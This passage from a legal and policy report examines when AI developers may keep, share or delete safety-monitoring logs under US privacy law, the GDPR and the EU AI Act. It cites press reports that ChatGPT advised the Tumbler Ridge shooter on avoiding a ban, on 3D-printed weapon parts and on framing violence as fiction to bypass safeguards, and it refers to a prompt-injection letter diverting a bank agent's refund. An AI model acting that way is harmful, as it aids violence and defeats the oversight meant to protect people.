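A less familiar exception lets a provider give the police content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to relate to a crime. An engineer who finds a murder plot while repairing a database could use it. A developer whose classifier searches for such plots would struggle to call the discovery inadvertent, which makes the exception less useful to companies that monitor more extensively.

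### Are prompts protected content?

This matters only if the Act covers AI services, and Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. She writes that for over twenty years courts have readily treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though the recipient is a computer. Courts have disagreed more about what counts as content, but they have included search queries and entries in web forms. A prompt is much like a search query. She would also protect the model's answer, because it too conveys the substance of the exchange.

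Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, want Congress to define "processing services" to suit modern technology. According to Pfefferkorn, they argue that the legislative history already shows that a prompt is content even if no second person receives it, and that AI companies are at least remote computing services. The wording of section 2702 gives them some support, because for remote computing services it covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent, which fairly describes a model's output.

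Federal investigators seem to agree. Pfefferkorn examined a warrant application to OpenAI in which an agent of Homeland Security Investigations cited the Act's provisions for both kinds of provider. She concedes that he may have copied the paragraph from his usual template for email. Even if he chose the words carefully, a warrant application is not a court's ruling on the question.

The argument that helps developers most under wiretap law is that they are parties to their users' chats. If so, a developer is presumably also the recipient of its users' prompts, and a recipient can consent to disclosure. OpenAI could then authorise itself to show a chat to anyone it liked. In *In re DoubleClick* (2001), a federal court in New York accepted a related argument, holding that websites could authorise an advertising company to obtain what visitors had sent to the sites. Pell and Salgado's view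 avoids this problem, because they hold that someone who has a computer process their data is not writing to anybody. But a developer that adopts this view to protect its users' chats will find it harder to claim, when a user sues over a classifier, that it was a party to the conversation.

### The California ruling on business purposes

A second difficulty is a July 2024 ruling by the California Court of Appeal. Prosecutors in San Diego had charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel. His lawyers hoped to prove self-defence and subpoenaed two years of Samuel's messages from Snap and Meta, which replied that the Act forbade them to comply. The court held that the Act did not protect the messages, because Snap and Meta could also use their customers' content for their own business purposes.

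The reasoning differs slightly for each kind of provider. An electronic communication service must protect content in "electronic storage", which includes copies kept for backup. The court thought a copy the company also keeps for profit falls outside this definition. A remote computing service must protect content that it holds "solely" to provide storage or processing, if it has no authority to access the content for other services, but users had given Snap and Meta wider permissions.

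Pell and Salgado object that nearly everything a company does has a profit motive, and that scanning for illegal content or security risks is part of the service. They point out that two federal appeal courts, the Ninth and Fourth Circuits, treat copies kept for the user's benefit as backup. They also read the rule on remote computing differently, arguing that "solely" matters only if the provider lacks wider permission, so content remains protected when the user has granted that permission. This reading is literal but odd, because the condition then does not apply to the companies that have permission to do more with the data.

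Pell and Salgado say that under the ruling, an email provider that scans messages for malware or child abuse material with its users' permission would lose the Act's protection for those messages. By the same logic, a developer's safety monitoring could take its logs outside the Act. The developer could then show them to an outside evaluator without needing an exception, but it could also sell them to a data broker, and it would have one less ground for resisting a subpoena in a divorce case. EFF, a US digital-rights group, joined CDT and the Mozilla Corporation in asking the California Supreme Court to reject the ruling. They argue that people reasonably expect a provider not to pass on their messages even if it has access to them.

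The court agreed to review the case in September 2024, and the parties finished their written arguments in January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. It had not decided the case by 31 July 2026, according to its list of pending cases (California Supreme Court, 2026). Until it does, the ruling under review has only persuasive force in other Californian courts, and it never bound federal ones. The dispute has also arisen in Oregon, where a man charged with murder sought records from Meta. The federal government filed a brief warning that such subpoenas could reach the messages of federal officers, victims and witnesses (United States, 2026). The Oregon Supreme Court (2026) declined to order disclosure "on this record at this time", which leaves room for another attempt.

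### One suspicious log and four recipients

Suppose a developer's monitor links two consumer accounts to one man. Over six weeks he has asked how to grow a dangerous bacterium and how to buy equipment without attracting attention. He has not named a target or a date. Assume that the Act covers the developer and that the developer's terms of service do not clearly establish his consent to sharing.

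**An outside evaluator** would need the content to judge whether the model's answers gave the man any real help. The exception for running the service might apply if the evaluator works under contract as part of the developer's own safety review. The more independent the evaluator is, the harder the exception is to invoke, because the service could run without an independent study. The developer can share statistics and metadata. It can also write new prompts on the same subject, run them through the model and share the results, because these are not a user's communications. A close paraphrase of what the man wrote would be risky, because it would still convey his meaning. The Act hardly affects most testing before release, because testers write those prompts themselves.

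**A rival developer** would want to know whether the man has moved to its service after a ban. The Act lets the first company pass on his name, email address, card details and login times, which the rival can then use to search its own logs. The first company may pass on the chats only if this is necessary to protect its own rights or property. Such a need would be plausible if he had broken into accounts or stolen computing time, but much less so if the only threat is to the public. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed exchanges of this kind for cyber threats, but not for biological ones.

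**A government AI institute**, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, might be better than a local police force at telling a serious project from idle curiosity. The emergency exception allows disclosure to any US agency, including CAISI, but six weeks of questions may not amount to an emergency. If the man has just said that his equipment has arrived, the developer has a good argument that they do. If he is still reading about methods, the danger may be grave without requiring disclosure "without delay". The developer could reply that it cannot tell how far he has got, and that it need only believe in good faith that the matter is urgent. Without the exception, the law bars the developer from giving CAISI even the metadata that it could give a rival company, and a state law on reporting AI incidents could not override this federal ban. Britain's AI Security Institute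 can receive metadata because it is not a US agency, but the emergency exception for content does not mention foreign governments.

**The police** can receive the log under the same emergency exception or obtain it with a warrant. But a warrant requires probable cause, which they are unlikely to have if nobody has told them about the user. Without an emergency, the developer may not volunteer his name, because that is an account record and the police are a governmental entity. The developer can close the accounts and keep the log in case someone else becomes suspicious of him. If he had asked the model for sexual images of children, the developer would have had to report him to NCMEC.

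The Act therefore has a gap for dangers that are severe but slow to develop. A developer might risk little by stretching the word "emergency" to cover them, because the test is good faith, the man would have to find out about the disclosure to sue, and few juries would sympathise with him. But stretching it would be much less attractive for an ambiguous violent fantasy, where the person is far more likely to be harmless.

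### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then disclosed that it had flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence. It had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided against it because the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the RCMP after the shooting.

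The attacker kept using ChatGPT after the ban. Follman's (2026) investigation, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, describes some of the conversations. *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) says that the chatbot gave tips on avoiding another ban. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) says that it also advised on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) adds that the chatbot suggested presenting violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards, but notes that Follman's article does not describe its sources. In late September Follman was still trying to get answers from OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa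 says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

American law probably governed OpenAI's decision even though the user was Canadian. In *Suzlon v. Microsoft* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act protects foreigners' emails on servers in the United States. If ChatGPT conversations count as content, OpenAI needed an exception to disclose them. The emergency exception does not require the danger to be imminent, so OpenAI's threshold was stricter than the statute on that point. But the exception mentions only US agencies, not foreign police such as the RCMP. American technology companies do answer emergency requests from foreign police, and a cautious company could have sent the chats to the FBI to pass on. OpenAI could have given the RCMP the user's name and account details without an exception.

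Canada's federal privacy law for businesses also applies to foreign companies with a real and substantial connection to the country. It lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company may also give information to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime someone is about to commit. Without seeing the chats of June 2025, it is hard to judge whether they gave such grounds, but neither country's privacy law required OpenAI to report them.

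Company policy was therefore the main obstacle, and OpenAI's later actions support this. Later in February it told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its criteria, so that a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed a target, a means and a time. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact, and said it would have referred the account it banned in June if the new criteria had applied then. It did all this without any change in the Stored Communications Act. The law may still have had an indirect influence, since OpenAI's old threshold resembles the statutory exception and its lawyers may have written the threshold with that exception in mind.

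OpenAI now faces multiple lawsuits over the shooting. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Both developments make it riskier for a company to stay silent. Until now, most of the legal risk came from disclosure, because a user can sue over an unlawful disclosure and the Act does not penalize a company for lawfully staying silent.

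### The case for a strict warrant rule

More referrals also mean that the police receive more innocent people's private writing. According to Pfefferkorn, more than a tenth of the world's population uses OpenAI's services every week. If OpenAI flagged one in 100,000 of those users for violent plans and referred every case, the police would receive reports on more than 8,000 people a week. These would include novelists, teenagers with morbid imaginations, and people who had turned to a chatbot because they could not face telling anyone else.

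Civil-liberties lawyers worry most about the state obtaining such records. Pfefferkorn points out that chatbots are more useful when they remember more, so the most useful ones hold the fullest record of a person's life. She wants companies to insist on a warrant. OpenAI's policy is to disclose user content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, whereas xAI's is to accept "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The FBI did use a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

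The Act offers weaker protection than these policies suggest. On some readings, the government can obtain content without a warrant if it is more than 180 days old or if the user has opened it. In their 2026 paper, Pell and Salgado propose replacing these rules with a warrant requirement for all content. Users would receive notice, and courts could exclude evidence the government obtained unlawfully. Their proposal would also clarify that the key exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it, so a company could still report an emergency voluntarily.

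Warrants can also be too broad. The warrant to OpenAI started from a prompt, and the company had to find the account behind it. Pfefferkorn fears that investigators will use the same method to ask for everyone who entered a given prompt. Police already use similar "geofence" warrants, which demand records of all phones near a certain place at a certain time. After Google began to comply with these, they grew to more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. An AI company could respond by keeping fewer logs, which would also leave its own safety team with fewer to examine.

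The US Supreme Court strengthened the case for warrants in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, when they obtain phone location data from a technology company. The government could previously argue that people give up their privacy in whatever they hand to a company. It is hard to see why location records would deserve protection but conversations would not. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the court left open whether the geofence warrant in the case was valid. Before the decision, Pfefferkorn expected years of litigation over how it would apply to AI, whatever the outcome.

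A strict warrant rule would do little damage to safety monitoring itself, because it limits what the government can demand. A developer could still read its own logs and report emergencies, and OpenAI could still have reported the attacker in June 2025. The rule would not help in the case of the man and his bacterium, because a judge can issue a warrant only after somebody has told the police enough to apply for one.

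## Data protection law: may agent logs be kept, and for how long?

In the EU, a company needs a justification for keeping logs, even if it never shows them to anyone. The GDPR covers almost everything a company can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, reading and deleting it. It contains no general exception for safety and sets no fixed deadline for deleting logs. Instead, it sets out principles, and a company must be able to show that its logging complies with each of them.

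### Why an agent's log is personal data

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice reads this definition broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were both the candidate's personal data. Opinions about a person therefore count, so when the German bank's agent writes in its reasoning text that the customer is probably right about the fee, that sentence is her personal data, just as her payment records are.

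Removing the names from a log rarely takes it outside the GDPR. A few payments with dates and amounts would identify the customer to anyone who could compare them with her account. The developer's position is less certain. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A developer that received only coded records might benefit from this ruling, but a log that includes a letter of complaint will usually contain the writer's name and address. A log is clearly outside the GDPR only if it concerns nobody, as with the record of an agent that converts weather data on a timer.

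The GDPR protects the customer even though she lives in California, because the bank is in the EU. The bank is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The developer is a "processor" as long as it only runs the model on the bank's instructions. If it also reads the traffic for a purpose of its own, such as finding out whether anyone is using its models to design weapons, it becomes a controller for that use under Article 28 and must justify it separately. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) mentions security as one such purpose in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) and accepts that the additional use can be legitimate.

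### Finding a legal basis

A controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, a public task, someone's vital interests, or legitimate interests. Consent is a poor basis for safety monitoring because people can withdraw it at any time, and an attacker would do so to avoid being monitored. A customer's contract covers handling her complaint, but hardly extends to monitoring the agent that handles it. Most safety monitoring must therefore rely on legitimate interests.

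The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, restates the test in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned must not override that interest. The bank can probably meet this test. The GDPR's recitals mention fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, and a hidden instruction that diverts a refund threatens both. The AEPD also expects this basis to cover the extra cybersecurity work that agents require, if the work is necessary and proportionate.

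The developer's case for keeping logs is weaker when it is looking for dangers to the public. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Meta could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to share with the police and prevent crime, because this was unrelated to its commercial activity. On a strict reading, a developer could not keep logs solely to catch people planning attacks. But a developer can answer that stopping criminals from using its own product is a commercial concern.

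The EDPB has taken a similar view of companies that host users' content. In its guidelines on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, it accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for voluntary investigations to detect illegal content. The EDPB (2026) reports that respondents to its consultation welcomed this. The analogy with AI monitoring is useful but incomplete, because much of what worries a safety team, such as a question about growing bacteria, is not illegal content.

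The balance of interests is hardest to judge for the bank's customer, who has never dealt with the developer. ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the British data protection authority's January 2026 work on AI agents, calls it "invisible processing" when people do not know that an organisation is using their information. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that obtains data from someone else must normally inform the person within a month. A developer that sees only the text of a complaint may be unable to contact the customer, and Article 14 excuses it if informing her would take disproportionate effort. The practical solution is for the bank's privacy notice to name the developer and describe the developer's monitoring. The notice also shifts the balance of interests in the developer's favour, because that balance depends partly on what people reasonably expect.

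### Purpose and minimisation

Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for a specific purpose and may not use it for an incompatible one. If the bank keeps logs to detect attacks, it may not then use them to rank its employees, which would also raise labour-law questions. Nor may the developer quietly train a model on them. The ICO warns against defining purposes so broadly that they cover every possible operation. The principle does little to obstruct safety monitoring. It is also less restrictive for monitoring than California's capability test, because a company can rely on a real commitment not to reuse the data.

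Minimisation causes more difficulty. A company may process only the data it needs for its purpose, and the ICO says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". But companies keep safety logs precisely because they might be useful in the future, since nobody can tell in advance which letter of complaint will contain a hidden instruction.

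A company can best justify collecting broadly by restricting what reviewers may see. The bank already has the customer files, so it could record which ones the agent opened rather than copy them. It could also replace names with codes and let reviewers open the full text only after an alert. The bank would still need to keep a copy of the letter, because an investigator would need the exact version the agent read.

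A company can also reduce the log by limiting what the agent can see. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by France's data protection authority (CNIL) and a French advisory council on AI (CIANum), gives the example of an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and documents. The agent can consult all of them to answer a single request, including material it does not need. If the bank's agent can open only the complaint and the disputed fee, the customer's other payments never enter the log, and the bank loses no evidence about what the agent did.

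### How long, and who can demand deletion?

Under the principle of storage limitation, a company may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, so the permitted period depends on what the monitor is looking for. A developer can find a single dangerous request within hours, but it would need older logs to connect the questions of the man who spent six weeks asking about bacteria and equipment. With a 30-day retention period, his first 12 days of questions would have been deleted by the end of the six weeks. A developer could reasonably keep suspicious conversations for longer than the millions that its classifier labels harmless, though the man's early questions might not have looked suspicious at the time.

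Regulators have accepted fairly long periods for other security logs. In a 2021 recommendation on logging, CNIL suggested keeping records of who consulted or changed personal data for six months to a year. Those records contain much less than an agent's log, so the same period would be harder to justify for complete prompts and telephone transcripts.

People can demand that a company erase their data when, for example, the company no longer needs it, or when they object to its use and the company has no compelling reason to continue. The right does not apply to data that the company needs for a legal claim or must keep under EU or national law. If the fraudster who planted the hidden instruction asks the bank to delete the log of his attack, the bank can refuse because it needs the log as evidence against him. The customer would have a stronger case, because a year after an uneventful refund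 the bank would struggle to explain why its safety team still needed a transcript of her call, although it would have to keep its accounting records.

Such a request is difficult to carry out. CNIL and CIANum note that a person may not know which agent collected the information, where the system stored it, whether the agent passed it on, or which company to ask. The right of access raises the same problem, and AEPD expects that access requests could cover people's prompts. A company can solve this by indexing its logs by person, but doing so also makes the logs more useful for watching people.

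### Health, religion and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR bars a company from processing data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, ethnic origin or sex life unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not among them. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

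Banks hold many of these items. A customer's file may show payments to a clinic or a trade union, and German banks withhold church tax on investment income, which reveals religion. The customer may also mention on the phone that she missed a deadline because she was in hospital. The ICO warns that agents may infer sensitive facts during unrelated tasks, and that valid explicit consent may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice.

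The exception for legal claims would cover the log of an actual fraud, but not routine logs of thousands of ordinary complaints. The exception for substantial public interest requires an EU or national law with specific safeguards. EU legislators have written such a law for detecting bias in AI systems, but not for safety logs. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they extended the bias-detection exception in July 2026.

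Taken literally, the ban would make much ordinary security work unlawful, since any email that a company scans for malware might mention an illness. The Court of Justice applied the ban more flexibly to search engines in *GC v CNIL* (2019), holding that Google had to respect it within its responsibilities and capabilities, by checking results when someone asked it to remove them. A developer whose model reads whatever customers send could ask for similar treatment. The argument would be weaker for the bank, which knows what its files contain. Until a court decides the point, sensitive data is probably the most serious legal weakness of logs that record everything.

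### The AI Act's duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* describes the matching duty for deployers in Article 26(6).

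These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it records events | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
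| Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| Chapter V | Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model and, for the most powerful models, manage systemic risks and report serious incidents; no express duty to keep logs of use | 2 August 2025 |

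The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended use, not their capability. Its list includes AI for sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. Frontier models are general-purpose models, and the law firm CMS notes that the rules for these have applied since August 2025, on a separate timetable. The logging articles apply to such a model only when someone builds it into a high-risk system.

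The bank's agent can move money and telephone customers, but settling a complaint about a fee is not on the list, so the agent is probably not high-risk. If the bank also let the agent decide who gets a loan, the system would be high-risk, and the bank would keep the logs with its other records under financial services law. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives this rule for providers that are financial institutions, and Article 26(6) has a similar one for deployers.

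### Do the two laws contradict each other?

Fazlioglu (2026) compares the AI Act with EU data protection law in *EU AI Act*, written for the privacy association IAPP, and finds "tension and inconsistency" between them in some places. She notes that logs kept under the AI Act may make it harder for people to exercise their rights of access, erasure and objection. A stronger claim would be that a company cannot obey both laws, because the AI Act requires six months of logs and data protection law requires early deletion.

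The wording does not support the stronger claim. Article 19 requires six months' retention "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, and specifically mentions data protection law. Article 2(7), in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the Act, says that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation, and the right to erasure does not apply to data that a company must keep to meet one. The logging duties will therefore provide a legal basis for the logs they require once they take effect.

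Each law refers to the other, which is somewhat circular. The sensible reading is that six months is the normal minimum for keeping records of events, and that data protection law controls how much personal detail those records contain. Article 12 requires the recording of "events" that make the system traceable, and does not expressly require complete prompts or telephone transcripts. A bank could not use Article 12 to justify recording every word of every call. A legal obligation would also not be enough for sensitive data, which needs its own exception under Article 9.

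The logging duty for high-risk AI systems does not apply until December 2027, so providers of those systems need another legal basis for their logs until then. Developers of general-purpose models will not have this duty even after that date. For their own safety monitoring, they must rely on legitimate interests or find a legal obligation in a more general rule.

The most promising general rule is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The EDPB has accepted a similarly broad duty as a legal basis in another field. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that online platforms may rely on their duty to protect minors if they can show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, but should not permanently store a user's age on the basis of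 that duty alone. By analogy, Article 55 might well support running a classifier that looks for weapons requests and keeping the requests it flags for longer. It would be harder to use Article 55 to justify keeping everyone's conversations for six months.

The AI Act thus helps most with systems such as credit scoring, and least with the general-purpose models that frontier oversight targets. Joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR could reduce the uncertainty. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in June 2026 that the EDPB and the European Commission were preparing them and might finish by the end of the year.

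### What regulators advise on agents

The February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, deals most directly with logs, which it regards as a kind of shadow memory. Logs can protect people by letting a company audit an agent's actions, trace mistakes and deter abuse. But they can become "hyper-surveillance" of the agent's users if they go beyond what privacy and security require. Staff may also misuse the logs, attackers may steal them, or the company may use them to adjust its models.

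The AEPD is particularly concerned about a model that serves many tasks, because its log collects prompts from all of them. The concern is greater when an outside company runs the model. The AEPD therefore recommends a "no log" or zero-retention policy for the model itself. The model's operator would keep only minimal data about each request's origin and type, while the organisation responsible for each task could log the content separately.

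This arrangement makes sense for the German bank, because the bank keeps the evidence about its own agent and the developer holds less information about the bank's customers. But if an attacker sent the same hidden instruction to 40 banks, each bank would have a record of one strange letter, and the developer, the only company whose systems handled all 40, would have deleted the text. The AEPD's own advice on gradual leaks of information includes continuous monitoring of long-term query patterns, which requires someone to keep the queries or at least a summary of them. Under the AEPD's model, each bank could monitor only its own queries.

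The ICO suggests that organisations may need a separate system, perhaps another agent, to monitor logs, interpret them and intervene. It also says it is unclear whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively. Automated review could mean that fewer people read private conversations, but the reviewing system would process the same personal data and would probably produce its own logs.

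The French bodies CNIL and CIANum write about "traceability" rather than logs. They recommend that users be able to reconstruct each task, including the personal data involved, the agents and outside services that took part, and the order of events. They also suggest real-time monitoring of agents' actions, alerts for unusual behaviour, and filters on every call to a model, not only on the user's first request. Filtering every call would help with the bank's letter, which enters the system after the employee has made an innocent request. CNIL and CIANum also propose that agents' memories expire automatically, but they give no period for keeping the record of a task.

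All three authorities treat some logging or tracing as part of good data protection practice. No European authority appears to have published a decision penalising a company for logging an AI system for safety. Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024, which the company challenged in court, concerned issues such as the legal basis for training and age checks. The closest cases are about employees. Amazon France Logistique's fine was for excessive monitoring, and in 2025 Italy's authority fined the region of Lombardy €50,000, partly for keeping logs of its staff's web browsing for 12 months.

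The lack of decisions is only weak evidence that safety logging is lawful. Agents are new, authorities investigate a small share of what companies do, and people rarely complain about logs they don't know about. Still, a company that logs for a defined safety purpose, restricts access and deletes on schedule seems to face only a modest risk of a fine. The Lombardy case suggests that keeping logs too long is a greater legal risk than having them.

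### Keeping a hash and deleting the text

One proposed compromise is to delete a log's text and keep a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, typically 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable text from its hash, or find a second text with the same hash.

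A company can also link the entries so that nobody can secretly remove or reorder them. If $x_n$ is the text of entry number $n$ and $H$ is the hash function, the company stores

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\ H(x_n)).$$

Each value depends on the one before it. If the company gives the latest value to an outsider every day, it cannot later rewrite the history without the outsider noticing. The company can delete the text $x_n$ and keep $H(x_n)$, and the chain can still be checked.

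A stored hash helps when another copy of the text exists. The bank still has the customer's letter, so an investigator can hash it and confirm that the agent read this exact version. The colleague's mailbox may still contain the email about the refund. But the agent's reasoning text probably existed only in the log. Once the bank deletes it, the investigator can prove that the agent wrote something at 10:42, but can't establish whether it noticed the hidden instruction, misunderstood it or followed it knowingly. Rerunning the agent may not help because, as the AEPD points out, small differences can lead an agent to take a different path.

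Hashes are good evidence against tampering but almost useless for detecting misuse. No one can search them for similar attacks, because if the attacker changes one word of the instruction for each bank, the 40 letters produce 40 unrelated hashes. With only hashes, a safety team also could not count dangerous requests, test a new classifier on old conversations or discover a kind of misuse that it had not thought of before the deletion.

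Hashing also protects privacy less than it seems to, because short, predictable records are easy to guess. If an entry contains only a refund of up to €1,000, there are 100,000 possible amounts in cents, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in less than a second. Adding a secret random number to each text before hashing prevents this, but an investigator then needs the number to check a record. Anyone who has the number can confirm a guess about the customer as easily as they can verify a genuine letter. A company that keeps these numbers should therefore assume that its hashes may still be personal data. If it destroys them, the privacy risk largely disappears, but the hashes can no longer be used to prove what the records said.

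### The New York Times order

Older law can also force a company to keep logs that it wants to delete. Parties to American civil lawsuits must preserve relevant evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete. The news organisations suing OpenAI had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to erase their conversations.

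The order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and business customers who used OpenAI's API without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days and objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June 2025.

For European users, the order created the kind of direct conflict that the AI Act's logging articles avoid. A legal obligation justifies processing under the GDPR only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI could try to rely on legitimate interests and the exception for legal claims. These arguments are plausible for chats that bear on the lawsuit, but much weaker for unrelated ones, such as a deleted conversation about someone's divorce.

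The parties later agreed to end the general duty, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI could resume its normal deletions for data created after 26 September. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case and continue preserving data from accounts the news organisations had identified. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats from 2022 to 2024 with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

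The preserved chats were of little use for safety monitoring because OpenAI stored them separately and said that only a small legal and security team could access them, to meet its legal obligations. But customers could see from the order that a promise to delete data after 30 days can be broken for reasons that neither they nor the developer control. The order did not cover customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve, and this gave other businesses a new reason to ask for the same arrangement.

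## Zero data retention: monitoring customers who are bound to secrecy

Banks, hospitals and law firms already had reasons to want zero data retention (ZDR) before the New York Times order. They are legally bound to protect other people's secrets and remain responsible for them when a supplier handles the data. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and a business needs its approval to get ZDR instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Someone with an ordinary personal account therefore cannot use it to avoid monitoring.

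### What the secrecy laws require

The main privacy statute for American banks is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which restricts how financial institutions share customers' personal information with outside companies. It does not forbid a developer to keep logs. A bank may give the data to a service provider under a contract that limits how the provider uses it, and the Act separately allows sharing to prevent fraud or protect the security of records. Monitoring for stolen passwords fits this second exception well, but the bank would have to rely on the service contract for monitoring that looks for weapons research. The burden on the bank is that it must choose its suppliers carefully and check on them afterwards.

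The German bank has similar work to do under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the bank's contract must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect and audit the developer. The rules for a few documents come closer to prohibiting disclosure. Reports by US bank examiners, for example, belong to the regulator, and a bank may show them to outsiders only on the regulator's terms.

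HIPAA, the US health-privacy law of 1996, also permits a developer to keep logs. A hospital may let an outside company handle patient information if the company signs a "business associate agreement". This contract must limit what the company does with the information, require it to report breaches, and make it return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible. The contract may also let the company use the information for its own management and administration, which probably includes checking its service for abuse. OpenAI tells customers with such an agreement that they may send patient information to certain services even when OpenAI retains the data.

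HIPAA still applies to a developer under ZDR, because the developer handles patient information while it answers the prompt. The US health department counts even a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key to them as a business associate under HIPAA. In practice, ZDR leaves fewer records for a thief to find in the developer's systems, so the hospital is less likely to have to notify thousands of patients of a breach.

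Law firms worry about legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of evidence. No general rule of privilege forbids a developer from keeping a firm's prompts, but a client can lose the protection by sharing the communication with outsiders. American courts make an exception for people whose help the lawyer needs, such as the accountant in *United States v. Kovel* (1961), and a developer bound by a confidentiality contract has a fair claim to similar treatment. In Germany, it is a crime for lawyers to reveal a client's secrets, but since 2017 they have been allowed to share the information a service provider needs if they bind the provider to secrecy.

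The uncertainty matters because a mistake could lose the client's case. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them and disclose them to others, including the authorities. The defendant had used a consumer account without a lawyer's direction, so the ruling is a poor guide to conversations held under a law firm's business contract. Still, a cautious firm will prefer that the developer have no conversations to disclose.

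These laws thus mostly make retention burdensome. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that more than 100 customers told the company the same. When a customer lets an additional company store its sensitive data, it has to notify all its own customers, update contracts, and apply its internal rules on storage and auditing.

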